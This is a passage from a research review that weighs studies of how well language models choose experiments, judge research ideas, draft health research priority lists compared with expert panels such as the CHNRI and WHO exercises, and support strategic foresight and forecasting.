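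So models already choose experiments at least as well as good specialists on short, measurable machine-learning problems. The benchmark does not test how well they choose the problem itself, which Jaffe and Sherburn list as a limitation. It also gives the model a reliable score after each experiment, which a funder never has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts in the comparison also still had the score.

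The models succeeded by adjusting and combining known methods. Another model classified 540 of their final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so this result doesn't count against the models. Forty hours of work on a well-defined task may not require invention.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured directly how much selection can contribute. Their research agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours of computing for each run. It normally wrote one candidate program at a time and ran it. In the new version, the agent wrote 15 candidates, and a model compared them in a knockout tournament and chose one to run. (Despite the paper's title, the selector was an ordinary model with no special training on preferences.)

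| How the agent chose the next program | Average score (1 = best published result) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates | 0.711 |
| A model ran small pilot experiments first | 0.729 |
| Ideal choice at each step, after running all candidates | 0.748 |

Choosing by reading the candidates captured about 40% of the gain that ideal choices would have brought, and choosing by pilot experiments captured about 70%, even though the pilots used up some of the agent's 24 hours. This is encouraging for agenda setting because funders can run pilots too. A small grant that tests a programme's riskiest assumption may be a better guide to its prospects than another round of reading by models or people. But Foster and colleagues could define a good choice by its score on a known task, and a pilot study can't show whether the question was worth asking.

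### Training models on past decisions

All of the judges so far were general-purpose models. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models specifically to judge research ideas. They reduced published articles in eight social sciences to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory, and trained the models to predict which of four prestige tiers each article's journal belonged to. The test articles were all published after June 2025 and were not in this training data.

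The best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing. In management, Gong and colleagues also had people and untrained models judge the same 120 pitches.

| Who predicted the journal's tier in management | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
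| Eleven leading untrained models, average | 31.1% |

These results are impressive for small models that cost very little to train, and they held up in several checks. A model trained only on articles published between 2015 and 2020 still got 46.7% of the 2025 pitches right. The trained models' confidence also tracked their accuracy, which was not true of the editors. Across the eight fields, the models were right about 95% of the time on the tenth of the pitches where they were most confident.

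However, the comparison with the editors is less favourable to the models than it looks. The model was trained on 4,479 examples of the sorting task, while the editors judged short pitches without the methods and results they normally read. Much of the difficulty also lies in placing the boundaries between tiers. When the task was to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier, three leading models without such training were right 74% to 79% of the time. Training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 84%. Setting priorities means ranking proposals, so this 8-point gain is more relevant to research agendas than the near doubling in the table.

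The results for untrained models also seem to conflict with TASTE, where most models scored near chance when comparing pairs of proposals, but the two tasks are quite different. The pitches came from real articles in journals of different standing, whereas a single model wrote all of the TASTE proposals. Journal prestige is also publicly known, and models may have learned a good deal about which topics and theories leading journals tend to publish.

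### Merit or past taste?

The models were trained on journal-based labels, so they learned to recognise what prestigious journals publish. This overlaps with merit, because editors and reviewers try to select good research, and thousands of their decisions together probably contain more information than any one reviewer's opinion. But prestigious journals also favour certain subjects, theories and ways of framing a question, so a model can learn which topics a journal usually publishes without learning anything about quality.

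Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation because untrained models scored near chance on the four tiers. This result does not rule the explanation out, since an untrained model has never seen which topics go with which tier in their classification. Some of their other results suggest that the models only partly learned what makes a research question good. After training in management, GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% in that field but averaged only 37.9% in the seven other social sciences. If it had mainly learned to recognize good questions, more of this skill should have carried over. A smaller model fell from 57.5% to 33.3% when the pitches were shortened, so it probably relied heavily on their wording.

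Gong and colleagues state that journal tiers are a proxy for merit, and that models trained on them may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant approaches. They propose using the models to sort submissions, with people handling the uncertain cases, rather than to replace peer review. The risk of inherited bias is greater for a research agenda than for a journal. A model trained on a funder's past decisions would quickly and consistently imitate the funder's previous committees. If those committees had neglected a disease for 20 years, the model would probably give it a low priority too.

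Citations are another possible training signal. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge model that learns from pairs of papers in the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other. A second model then learns to write ideas that the judge rates highly. Comparing papers within a field and year removes some distortions, but papers in crowded areas still have an advantage. Training an idea generator on citation counts could therefore strengthen the tendency to extend popular research.

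Without such training, models may be bad at predicting citations. In an informal 2025 test, none of three leading models did well at ranking 38 reinforcement learning papers by how fast they would gather citations, given a short description of each paper's main idea. The test was small and had no human comparison, so it gives little evidence of how well a person would have done.

A more convincing test of merit would check whether a trained judge's preferences predict outcomes that editors don't decide, such as whether a finding replicates or a treatment reaches patients. None of these studies does this.

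### Preferences for some topics over others

Setting an agenda involves comparing questions from different areas, so it matters whether a model systematically favours certain topics. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, looked for such preferences in 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. Two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, scored each article five times for rigour, originality and significance, using the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. Thelwall then checked which words were more common in the higher-scoring half of the articles.

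GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to research on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to research involving patients, students and surveys. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring ones, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3% respectively. The model also gave higher scores to articles that used "we", so writing style may affect the scores too.

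Thelwall acknowledges that these differences could reflect real differences in quality. Human assessors in the UK have also tended to give lower scores to education and qualitative research. Comparing the two models provides better evidence of bias. Relative to GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma gave higher scores to machine-learning research, among other systematic differences. The two models can't both be right about the same articles, so at least one must be biased. Still, they ranked the 15 journals in nearly the same order.

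The study covers published articles and two fairly modest models, so the preferences it found may not apply to proposals or to stronger models. If they do, they would matter a great deal in global health, because CHNRI exercises often favour delivery research, which relies on patients, surveys and health workers. A model with GPT-OSS-120B's preferences would tend to rank that research lower and laboratory biology higher, even though its score for each proposal could look reasonable. A funder could check for this by having two or three different models score the same proposals and comparing their average scores by topic, but this would not reveal a bias that all the models share.

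## How do model-written priority lists compare with those of expert panels?

Models' priority lists cover much the same themes as those of expert panels, but their items are usually broader. Two published studies compared a model's list with the result of a full CHNRI exercise. In both, the experts worked through several stages of proposing and scoring, while the model answered a one-sentence request. The studies are therefore weak evidence about whether models or experts could set better priorities, but they do compare whole lists, unlike most of the evidence on research ideas.

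### The WHO exercise on traditional medicine

The larger comparison comes from *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which covers treatments such as herbal medicine, acupuncture and meditation. In November 2023, the WHO invited 120 specialists to submit ideas. Forty-four of them sent in 160, which the management team edited into 157. Starting in May 2024, 34 experts, half from high-income countries and half from low- and middle-income countries, scored the ideas on five criteria close to the standard CHNRI set. The scores ranged from 41% to 90%.

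On 25 March 2025, the team gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 the same one-sentence request for a ranked list of the field's ten main research priorities worldwide. Here are five of the ten ranks, with the items shortened.

| Rank | Experts | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effect of traditional medicine on blood sugar and diabetes | Evidence for safety and efficacy | Efficacy and safety evaluation | Standard research methods and protocols |
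| 2 | Harmful interactions between herbs and drugs in older patients | Integration into primary health care | Understanding of mechanisms | Research capacity and training |
| 3 | Traditional exercise to prevent frailty in old age | Regulation, quality assurance and standardisation | Global health integration | Advocacy for more research funding |
| 7 | Acupuncture and manual therapies for wounds and limb salvage in arterial disease | Indigenous knowledge and biodiversity | Mental health and psychological interventions | Patient-centred and individualised care |
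| 10 | Barriers to using traditional medicine in the health system | Equity, access and cultural acceptability | Economic and health system impact | Integration with conventional medicine |

Most of the experts' items name a health problem, and some also name a treatment or a group of patients. Most of the models' items are headings that could each cover many studies. One of Grok's items, advocacy for funding, is not a research question.

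Ahn and colleagues found that the experts and the models shared four themes: efficacy and safety, chronic disease, mental health, and integration into health systems. None of the models' lists mentioned frailty or particular uses of acupuncture. In the abstract, Ahn and colleagues say that the models in general emphasized research capacity, policy and systems, but in the results they attribute the emphasis on capacity, funding and policy to Grok 3 alone. ChatGPT's list also ranks regulation and primary care highly, which gives the broader claim about systems some support, but only Grok 3's list supports the claim about research capacity.

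Ahn and colleagues judged the overlap by theme and gave no rule for what counts as a match. Some of their matches are generous, such as treating Grok's item on patient-centred care as related to mental health. A stricter reader could easily find much less overlap in the same lists.

A bigger problem is that broad headings match almost any idea. "Efficacy and safety evaluation" covers all but one of the experts' top ten ideas, the exception being barriers in the health system. It presumably also covers many ideas that the experts ranked far lower. The hard part of the exercise was choosing ten ideas out of 157, and such a broad heading is no evidence that a model could make that choice.

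The experts' list was more specific than the models' lists but still quite general, and its ideas are also far from ready to fund. Its top priority does not name a medicine, a type of patient or a comparison treatment. *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises* (2025) includes vague priorities among the common criticisms of expert exercises, along with high costs and little impact.

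### How much of the difference comes from the brief?

The experts and the models had different tasks. The WHO team asked each expert for three to five research ideas that addressed critical gaps in knowledge. Scorers then judged whether each idea could reduce disease, work in practice and help disadvantaged groups. A proposal to train researchers would probably score badly on disease reduction, even if it were useful in the long run. The models received none of these criteria, so it is not surprising that their lists included items that would have scored badly on them.

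The comparison also covers only the experts' top ten, so it does not show why research capacity is absent from them. The experts may have proposed it and scored it low, which would mean that they and the models disagree about priorities. If no expert proposed it, the models may have found a real gap in the experts' list.

The experts' own disagreements give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect between a model's list and a panel's. Ahn and colleagues ranked the 157 ideas separately for scorers from richer and poorer countries. Both groups scored the same list against the same criteria, but their top tens share only four ideas: diabetes, herb–drug interactions, blood fats and frailty. That is still more than chance would produce, since two random selections of ten from 157 would share fewer than one on average. Some of the disagreement reflects different health needs, and some is probably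 noise, because each group had only 17 scorers.

Ahn and colleagues also measured agreement on each idea. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of experts who answered yes, "uncertain" and no on a criterion, agreement on that criterion is

$$\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

and an idea's agreement score is the average over the five criteria. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, 0.5 if the experts split evenly between two answers, and a third if they split evenly between all three. The diabetes idea scored 0.73, which is about what a 90–10 split would give. The median idea scored only 0.47, so the experts were very divided on a typical idea. A model that disagreed with the panel about the middle of the ranking would often have a large minority of the panel on its side.

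### The 2024 exercise on pandemic preparedness

The first comparison of this kind used a much older model, ChatGPT 3.5. For *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (Song, Adeloye and colleagues, 2024), the International Society of Global Health collected 163 ideas from its members, and 42 experts scored them. On 28 July 2023, the team asked the model in one sentence for "the greatest research priorities for global pandemic preparedness", in order of importance. It returned 14 items, each with a sentence or two of explanation.

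| Theme | Experts' ideas (rank) | ChatGPT's item (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Scale up production in low- and middle-income countries (1) | New types of vaccine and faster approval (1) |
| International bodies | How the WHO and others can better support poorer countries (2) | Global coordination and governance (8) |
| Surveillance | Make it faster and more accurate (3) | Data sharing, early warning and diagnostics (3) |
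| Supply chains | Four ideas (4, 8, 14, 19) | Supply chains and stockpiling (9) |
| Disadvantaged groups | Five ideas (6, 9, 11, 12, 16) | Vulnerable populations (10) |
| Links between human and animal health | Test an early-warning system based on them (20) | Collaboration between human and veterinary medicine (5) |
| Economic and social impact | None in the top 20 | Impact analysis (14) |

ChatGPT's other items were antiviral drugs (2), public health systems (4), human behaviour (6), pathogen genomics (7), misinformation (11), new technologies (12) and ethics (13). Song and colleagues matched every item except economic and social impact to one in the experts' top 20. They describe many of the similarities as "striking".

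Several of the 13 matches out of 14 are loose, which makes the total less impressive. Song and colleagues count ChatGPT's items on animal health and genomics as generally covered by the experts' fifth idea, to summarise the lessons of COVID-19. They match the item on human behaviour to the experts' 13th idea, an index of how prepared countries are. They also treat new technologies as covered, although they report that the experts gave low priority to chatbots in primary care.

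The two lists agree on first place, but their top items differ greatly in content. ChatGPT's is mainly about inventing vaccines and approving them quickly, with a brief mention of production and distribution. The experts' is about making existing kinds of vaccines and medicines in poorer countries, through regional production hubs, shared technology and staff training. A funder who followed ChatGPT's description would mostly pay for laboratory science and work on regulation, while one who followed the experts' would mostly pay for studies of manufacturing and policy.

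Nine of the experts' top 20 ideas explicitly concern low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), while none of ChatGPT's 14 items mentions them. Song and colleagues attribute the differences between the lists to ChatGPT's more theoretical output and the experts' recent experience of COVID-19. They are probably partly right, since ChatGPT gave September 2021 as the date of its last update. But the experts also had to judge, on the scoring form, whether each idea would reduce the impact of a pandemic "especially in LMICs", and the prompt to ChatGPT contained nothing similar.

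In the study, ChatGPT wrote its own list and did not score any of the 163 ideas that the experts scored. The researchers then looked for similarities between its list and the experts' priorities. Later descriptions make this sound like a stronger test than it was. *Ideometrics*, a 2025 article on methods for evaluating ideas, presents it as a comparison of a model's scoring with the experts'. The three models in the traditional-medicine study also wrote their own lists, so neither study shows how a model would have ranked the options that the experts faced.

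### Studies without an expert list

Several other studies had a model write priorities or questions but had no expert list to compare them with. In *Can ChatGPT Provide Useful Guidance to Assess the Current State* (Wieczorek, Kliegel and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 proposed topics and questions for social science research on ageing. Its top five priorities were digital integration, climate change and older people, mental health, ageing in diverse contexts, and ageing after the pandemic. Wieczorek and colleagues consider such a list a useful summary of what organisations have published online, and suggest using it as material for expert panels. They also warn that nobody can see which values lie behind the selection. The warning seems right, because a summary of published views will favour whoever publishes the most.

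Zhang, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-assisted research question development in public health*, looked at narrower questions about WIC, the US programme that provides food for low-income women, infants and young children. They used ChatGPT-4 and MixerBox Scholarly, a plug-in for academic work, to generate research questions about a proposal to let families exchange their juice for a $3 fruit and vegetable voucher. They gave both tools the government's summary of about 4,200 public comments on the proposal. Over three weeks in May 2024, three researchers collected 90 questions. Two of the researchers first gave the tools 21 relevant research articles, and the third gave them none.

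Six WIC specialists from government, universities, industry and a non-profit scored 40 randomly drawn questions, three of which came up twice, from 1 to 5. Questions written with the articles averaged 3.41 overall and those written without them averaged 3.54, a difference that could easily be chance. There is no sign that the articles helped, perhaps because the summary of comments already contained enough to write a reasonable question.

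The scores depended much more on the rater than on the literature. The strictest rater, a senior WIC researcher, gave an average of 2.33 for relevance, while the other five averaged between 3.50 and 4.20. The best- and worst-rated questions about administration were also nearly identical. One was about the challenges state agencies would face in adding several voucher options to their computer systems, and the other was about the "implications" of those options for the systems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first question being more specific. That is plausible, but the six raters disagreed so much that part of the gap is probably noise.

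Zhang and colleagues conclude that the questions were of acceptable quality, but they state that they had no human-written questions for comparison. The government had already chosen the policy under study, so the result shows that a 2024 model could write decent questions about a given policy change, which is a much smaller task than deciding what nutrition research should study.

*Evaluating the use of large language model in identifying top research questions*, an early test from 2023, had a similar design. Three gastroenterologists rated 20 questions from ChatGPT and, again, none from experts.

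### Does it matter which model writes the list?

The choice of model affects the list. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026), in *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, asked five tools to list the 20 greatest priorities for improving the treatment of cancer, HIV, COVID-19 and Alzheimer's disease. They compared the tools in pairs, using text embeddings to match each of one tool's top ten items with the most similar item in the other's top 20. The matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.73. DeepSeek and Perplexity were the least alike, averaging 0.66 or 0.68 depending on which tool's top ten was used.

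On Alzheimer's disease, DeepSeek's list included drugs that target a risk gene and ways to protect the connections between nerve cells. Perplexity's included support for caregivers and better delivery of care. The same contrast appeared three weeks later, with both the original prompt and a reworded one. A health agency that used only one of these tools would therefore get lists consistently slanted towards either laboratory medicine or public health, and might mistake them for neutral summaries of the field.

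DeepSeek's list is also relevant to the WHO comparison. The prompt was nearly the same as those in the CHNRI studies, yet many of the items were highly technical and named particular drugs, genes and cell types. Model-written lists are therefore not inherently vague, and a prompt that specified the level of detail would probably remove much of the vagueness.

Garry and colleagues recommend Gemini to anyone who wants to use a single tool, because its priorities were the most similar to those of the other tools. This is reasonable for someone who wants a typical list, but similarity is not evidence of quality. Garry and colleagues say that they did not judge how good the priorities were, and that the validity of such lists is still an open question.

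### Delphi panels, patients and horizon scans

The closest comparison with a Delphi panel concerns forecasts, not priorities. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, took 180 statements about the use of AI in pathology by 2030, which 24 experts had rated from 1 to 7 for a study published in 2023. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 rated the same statements five times each at three temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.)

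Pantanowitz and colleagues counted a statement as agreed if the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than one point. By this standard, the experts agreed on 78% of the statements and the models on 83% to 100%. However, the models' figures reflect only how consistently each model repeated its own ratings. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so this consistency means very little, and Pantanowitz and colleagues caution that it is not evidence of validity. The study also omitted feedback between rounds, which is the central feature of the Delphi method.

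The models' median rating equalled the experts' on at most 47% of the statements. Fewer of the differences were statistically significant at higher temperatures, which Pantanowitz and colleagues interpret as closer agreement with the experts. But higher temperatures also scatter the models' answers, which makes differences harder to detect, and the share of statements on which GPT-4o's median equalled the experts' hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Some of the agreement may also reflect leakage, because the experts' study was freely available online and may have been in the models' training data.

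Two other studies from 2026 are related but do not compare model-written priority lists with those of expert panels. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could revise a panel's statements after the first round as a human reviewer does, a task that involves editing rather than setting priorities. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, five models listed and ranked the risks of using AI in lung procedures. The study presents the results as hypotheses for a future Delphi panel, not as a substitute for one.

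No published study appears to compare a model's list with the result of patient-led priority setting. *Ethics and health research priority setting* describes the best-known version, run by the James Lind Alliance. Patients, carers and clinicians submit questions about a condition, and usually 60 to 70 remain after those already answered are removed. A survey that gives patients and clinicians equal weight reduces these to 20 or 30, and a workshop of 12 to 30 people agrees on a top ten. Researchers can take part only if they are also clinicians, patients or carers. Comparing a model's list with one of these would be especially informative because models learn largely from published text, which probably represents researchers' interests much better than patients'.

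No study seems to have compared a model-written list with an expert horizon scan either. According to Seymour and colleagues, expert scanners can use information that is not yet online and notice issues that have no established keywords. Automated searches cover more material but need careful filtering. Asking a model in one line for the greatest priorities would be a poor test, because a scan deliberately excludes issues that everyone already considers important.

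The models in the two CHNRI comparisons are also old. The newest, Grok 3, dates from early 2025, and there appears to be no comparison with a model from 2026. Current models would almost certainly write more detailed lists, but it is an open question whether they would choose better priorities, which is a different skill.

### What agreement can show

Song and colleagues regard ChatGPT's list as a welcome "validation" of the experts' list, although they deny that any AI tool is a gold standard. Rudan, one of the organisers of the exercise, goes further and expects that human and AI views will strengthen confidence in a conclusion wherever they agree. This can be true, but it depends on how likely a match would be if the experts were wrong. By Bayes' rule,

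$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{poor} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{poor})},$$

where "good" means that one of the experts' priorities deserves its place and "match" means that it also appears in the model's list.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the panel's priorities are good, and that a model's list matches 60% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones. A match then raises the probability that a priority is good from 70% to 78%. If the model's headings are so broad that they match 95% of both kinds, a match leaves the probability at 70%.

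Shared sources also weaken the evidence. The models in both CHNRI studies answered before the experts' results were published, so direct copying is unlikely, but earlier agendas were available. Ahn and colleagues count more than 200 CHNRI exercises, and the WHO has long called for more research, policy and regulation in traditional medicine. A model that has learned a field's published opinions will tend to share the field's oversights, and its agreement with the experts would then be falsely reassuring.

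Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. When a model lists an item that the experts did not, the panel may have overlooked it, the item may be a poor idea, or the mismatch may result from the different instructions. Distinguishing between these explanations requires assessing the item on its merits, which neither CHNRI study did.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would begin before an expert exercise publishes its results, so that they could not be in the model's training data. The management team would give the experts and the model the same brief, specifying the region, population, time frame, tolerance for risk, scoring criteria and number of ideas to submit. The model would have access to the literature, as the experts do. The team would also decide in advance how many times to run the model and how to choose among its answers, so that no one could improve its list by picking the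 best items.

Suppose the experts and the model each supply 80 ideas. An editor who does not know the sources would put all 160 into the same format, with similar length and detail. About 50 experts who had not submitted ideas would then score the mixed list on the usual criteria. They would also guess whether each idea came from an expert or the model, so the team could check whether the blinding had worked.

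If the source made no difference, about 10 of the top 20 ideas would come from the model, and 6 to 14 would be unsurprising. Fifteen or more from one source would be fairly good evidence that the scorers preferred its ideas. The team should also record whether each idea names a population, an intervention and an outcome, because scorers may find it hard to say no to a vague idea.

Ranking needs a separate test, in which the model scores all 160 ideas on the same criteria. A sensible benchmark is how well one half of the panel predicts the other half's scores. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used a similar benchmark to test appraisal of cancer research papers. The models' long answers overlapped with individual experts' answers about as much as the experts' answers did with each other. The models' answers overlapped even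 more with each other, so agreement between several models would be a poor substitute for agreement with people.

Scoring ideas one at a time doesn't measure how much they overlap, so the team could also build two agendas with the same budget, one from the experts' ideas and one from the model's. A second panel would then judge which agenda has fewer serious gaps, without knowing the source of either.

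All of this still measures expert approval, and Si and colleagues found in their execution study that approval of a proposal can be a poor predictor of its results. The last step would be to fund some ideas from each source, choosing at random among those with similar scores, and to check years later whether each study answered its question and whether anyone used the answer. This would be slow and imprecise. Even if 30% of the projects from one source succeeded and 70% from the other, the funder would need about 21 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

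## How well do models serve strategic foresight in government and business?

Models now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters on questions that somebody has already written. Foresight involves much more than answering such questions. Plenty of evidence shows that practitioners use models for the rest of the work, but there is little evidence on how good the results are. Nearly all the evidence concerns one part of a foresight exercise at a time.

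Suppose a water ministry wants to plan for 2045. Its team first scans for early signs of change, such as a new industry that needs a lot of cooling water. It groups hundreds of these signs into a few themes and writes scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future might turn out. It may then estimate how likely certain events are. Finally, it works out what the ministry should do now, such as buying land for a reservoir.

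### What practitioners use models for

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, found through three professional networks. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that two-thirds of them used AI in their foresight work. Of these users, 69% used it to analyse trends or cluster signals, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for new issues.

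Users most often named saving time as a benefit (39%), well ahead of new ideas (12%). Their most common complaint was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal (30%). Others objected that they could not see where a claim came from (12%), or that the output relied heavily on English-language, Western and historical material (10%). Respondents also reported that AI handles unknown or unlikely developments poorly, though scans are largely meant to find them.

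These are opinions, and the survey did not check them against results. People who belong to foresight networks and answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are. Among respondents with experience using AI for foresight, 43% considered it highly useful or essential, compared with 16% of those without. The report concludes that experience makes people value AI more, but it's also possible that people who found it useless stopped using it. The complaints are uncertain too, because someone who thinks that models miss weak signals may have tried only a general chatbot from 2025.

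### Reproducing five national exercises

Letaba and Fanta (2025), in *Data-Driven Technology Foresight in Data-Deprived Countries*, tested whether a custom version of GPT-4, set up as a "Foresight Strategist", could reproduce the results of official national technology foresight exercises in five countries. They ran each prompt three times, at a temperature of 0.6 to limit randomness. They counted how many of the technology domains in each official report the model had also named, for three lists: possible futures, plausible or probable futures, and the futures the country preferred.

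| Country (year of report) | Possible | Plausible or probable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana (2023) | 10 of 13 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| Japan (2019) | – | 11 of 16 | 5 of 12 |
| Malaysia (2017) | 158 of 284 | 45 of 95 | 9 of 21 |
| South Africa (2019) | 54 of 80 | 19 of 31 | 6 of 9 |
| South Korea (2022) | 154 of 241 | – | 7 of 15 |
| Average across countries | 66% | 60% | 51% |

Letaba and Fanta conclude that AI is excellent for horizon scanning and that choosing a preferred future should remain a human task. The falling percentages are poor evidence for the second conclusion, though it may well be right. South Africa's rate hardly changed between the first list and the last, and the averages cover different sets of countries. Short lists are also much harder to match by chance. If South Korea's 15 preferred domains came from its list of 241, a random choice of 15 from that list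 would include about one of them on average. The model matched seven, which could be more impressive than matching 154 of the 241.

These figures are hard to judge because Letaba and Fanta do not report what counted as a match, how many domains the model named, or how they combined the three runs. A long list of broad headings would match most reports quite well, as it did in the CHNRI comparisons.

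Leakage is another problem. All five reports came out before the test, and Letaba and Fanta acknowledge that GPT-4 was probably trained on them, which would inflate its scores. Botswana's report is the newest and had the highest match rate for possible futures, so memorization may not fully explain the scores, but 13 domains are too few to tell. Even without leakage, the test would mostly show that a model can name technologies governments already consider important, which is not the purpose of a horizon scan.

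The study was meant to help countries without foresight institutions, which could benefit from a cheap first list of topics. But every country in the test already had a published foresight report. A model would probably do worse for a country with little published about it, and this test cannot show how much worse.

### Clustering signals and writing scenarios

The best-known government pilot took place in Australia, where a state government used language models to process documents and draft scenarios. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* (Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models made data processing more efficient and showed potential to improve scenarios, but that experts still had to check and oversee the work.

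Much more striking numbers appear in QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a promotional page from the Queensland University of Technology, where Picavet and colleagues work:

- 60–70% fewer staff hours
- about 60% lower costs, partly from hiring fewer consultants
- 95.2% less effort on extracting material by hand
- eight scenarios instead of the usual four

The page gives no method for any of these figures. The 95.2% may come from an actual count, because the software removed passages that repeated each other's meaning, and passages are easy to count before and after. Savings in hours and money are harder to establish because they depend on how much time and money the exercise would have taken without the models, and QUT does not describe a parallel exercise done without them.

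Estimates of the time AI saves depend heavily on the baseline. According to QUT, ordinary scenario planning often takes 12 to 18 months, but UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes AI cutting a process from days to minutes. In the OECD and World Economic Forum survey, the speed-up for the simplest and most common uses was only about 10–15%. A purpose-built system could save much more, but the 60% figure will remain a claim by the project's own university until someone times two comparable exercises.

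Removing duplicates can also hide unusual signals, a loss that counting saved hours would not measure. Software that merges passages with similar meanings needs a similarity threshold. If the threshold is loose, a report that one town's wells are failing for an unfamiliar reason could disappear into a large cluster about drought, and the water ministry would lose the kind of signal it was scanning for. The ministry could test for this by planting some unusual signals among the documents and counting how many survive as separate items.

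Scenarios are harder to test than clusters because, like horizon scans, they are meant to prepare people for the future rather than predict it. Eight scenarios are no better than four if they all vary the same theme. QUT recommends using a model's hallucinations as a source of imaginative futures. This is reasonable when the model invents events in 2045, but a scenario that starts from a false claim about today's reservoirs will mislead its readers.

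Some of the value of scenarios comes from the discussion among the people who write them. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* explores how generative AI can help stakeholders build scenarios together, using recycling in Sweden as its case. No published study appears to have given some planning teams model-written scenarios and others expert-written ones, without revealing which was which, and compared the resulting plans.

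### Predicting which ventures will raise money

Forecasts are much easier to score. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models and people predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects had all launched after the models' training cutoffs and were still raising funds. Csaszar and colleagues published the predictions before the results came in, so the models could not have seen the results.

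The models, managers and investors all used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and the projects were then ranked based on their wins. The 346 managers, recruited online, covered the same 870 comparisons as a group, with each person making three. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital tools.

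The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between project $i$'s predicted and actual rank, and there are $n$ projects without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With four projects, a forecast whose only error is swapping the top two has $\sum d_i^2 = 2$, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0.

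| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The last column shows the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects. Picking at random would give about 19%.

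The models clearly beat the managers at ranking. Gemini's lead over the best investor (0.74 to 0.45) is less certain, since it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about 20 models, which nobody could have known in advance, and the models averaged about 0.51, only slightly above the best investor. Csaszar and colleagues give the best human's accuracy on pairs as 67% in their results but roughly 60% in other parts of the paper, and the lower figure makes the gap look larger.

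The money column depends on very few projects. The published figures imply that the top five raised about $1.17 million, including $482,000 from one project. All 30 projects raised about $1.33 million, so a list without that project could capture at most about 72% of the top five's total. The managers' surprisingly good score may therefore be due to one or two projects that most people could tell would sell.

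A second round, with 26 other projects and no human forecasters, gave slightly lower correlations for the models. Models that did well in the first round tended to do well in the second, but the relationship was only moderate.

Csaszar and colleagues concede that sceptics of AI in strategy could accept all of these results. The sceptics argue that strategy depends on forming a new theory of what could work when there is little past data. Kickstarter projects have short descriptions, quick results and many predecessors. Predicting their appeal is much more like the first screening of applications to an innovation fund than like working out what a water ministry will need in 20 years, where the outcome also depends on what the ministry does.

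### How models compare with expert forecasters

The broadest comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark that uses only questions about future events. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset" questions come from templates applied to sources such as economic statistics, while its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

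Models have quickly become better at forecasting. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would match them in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models.

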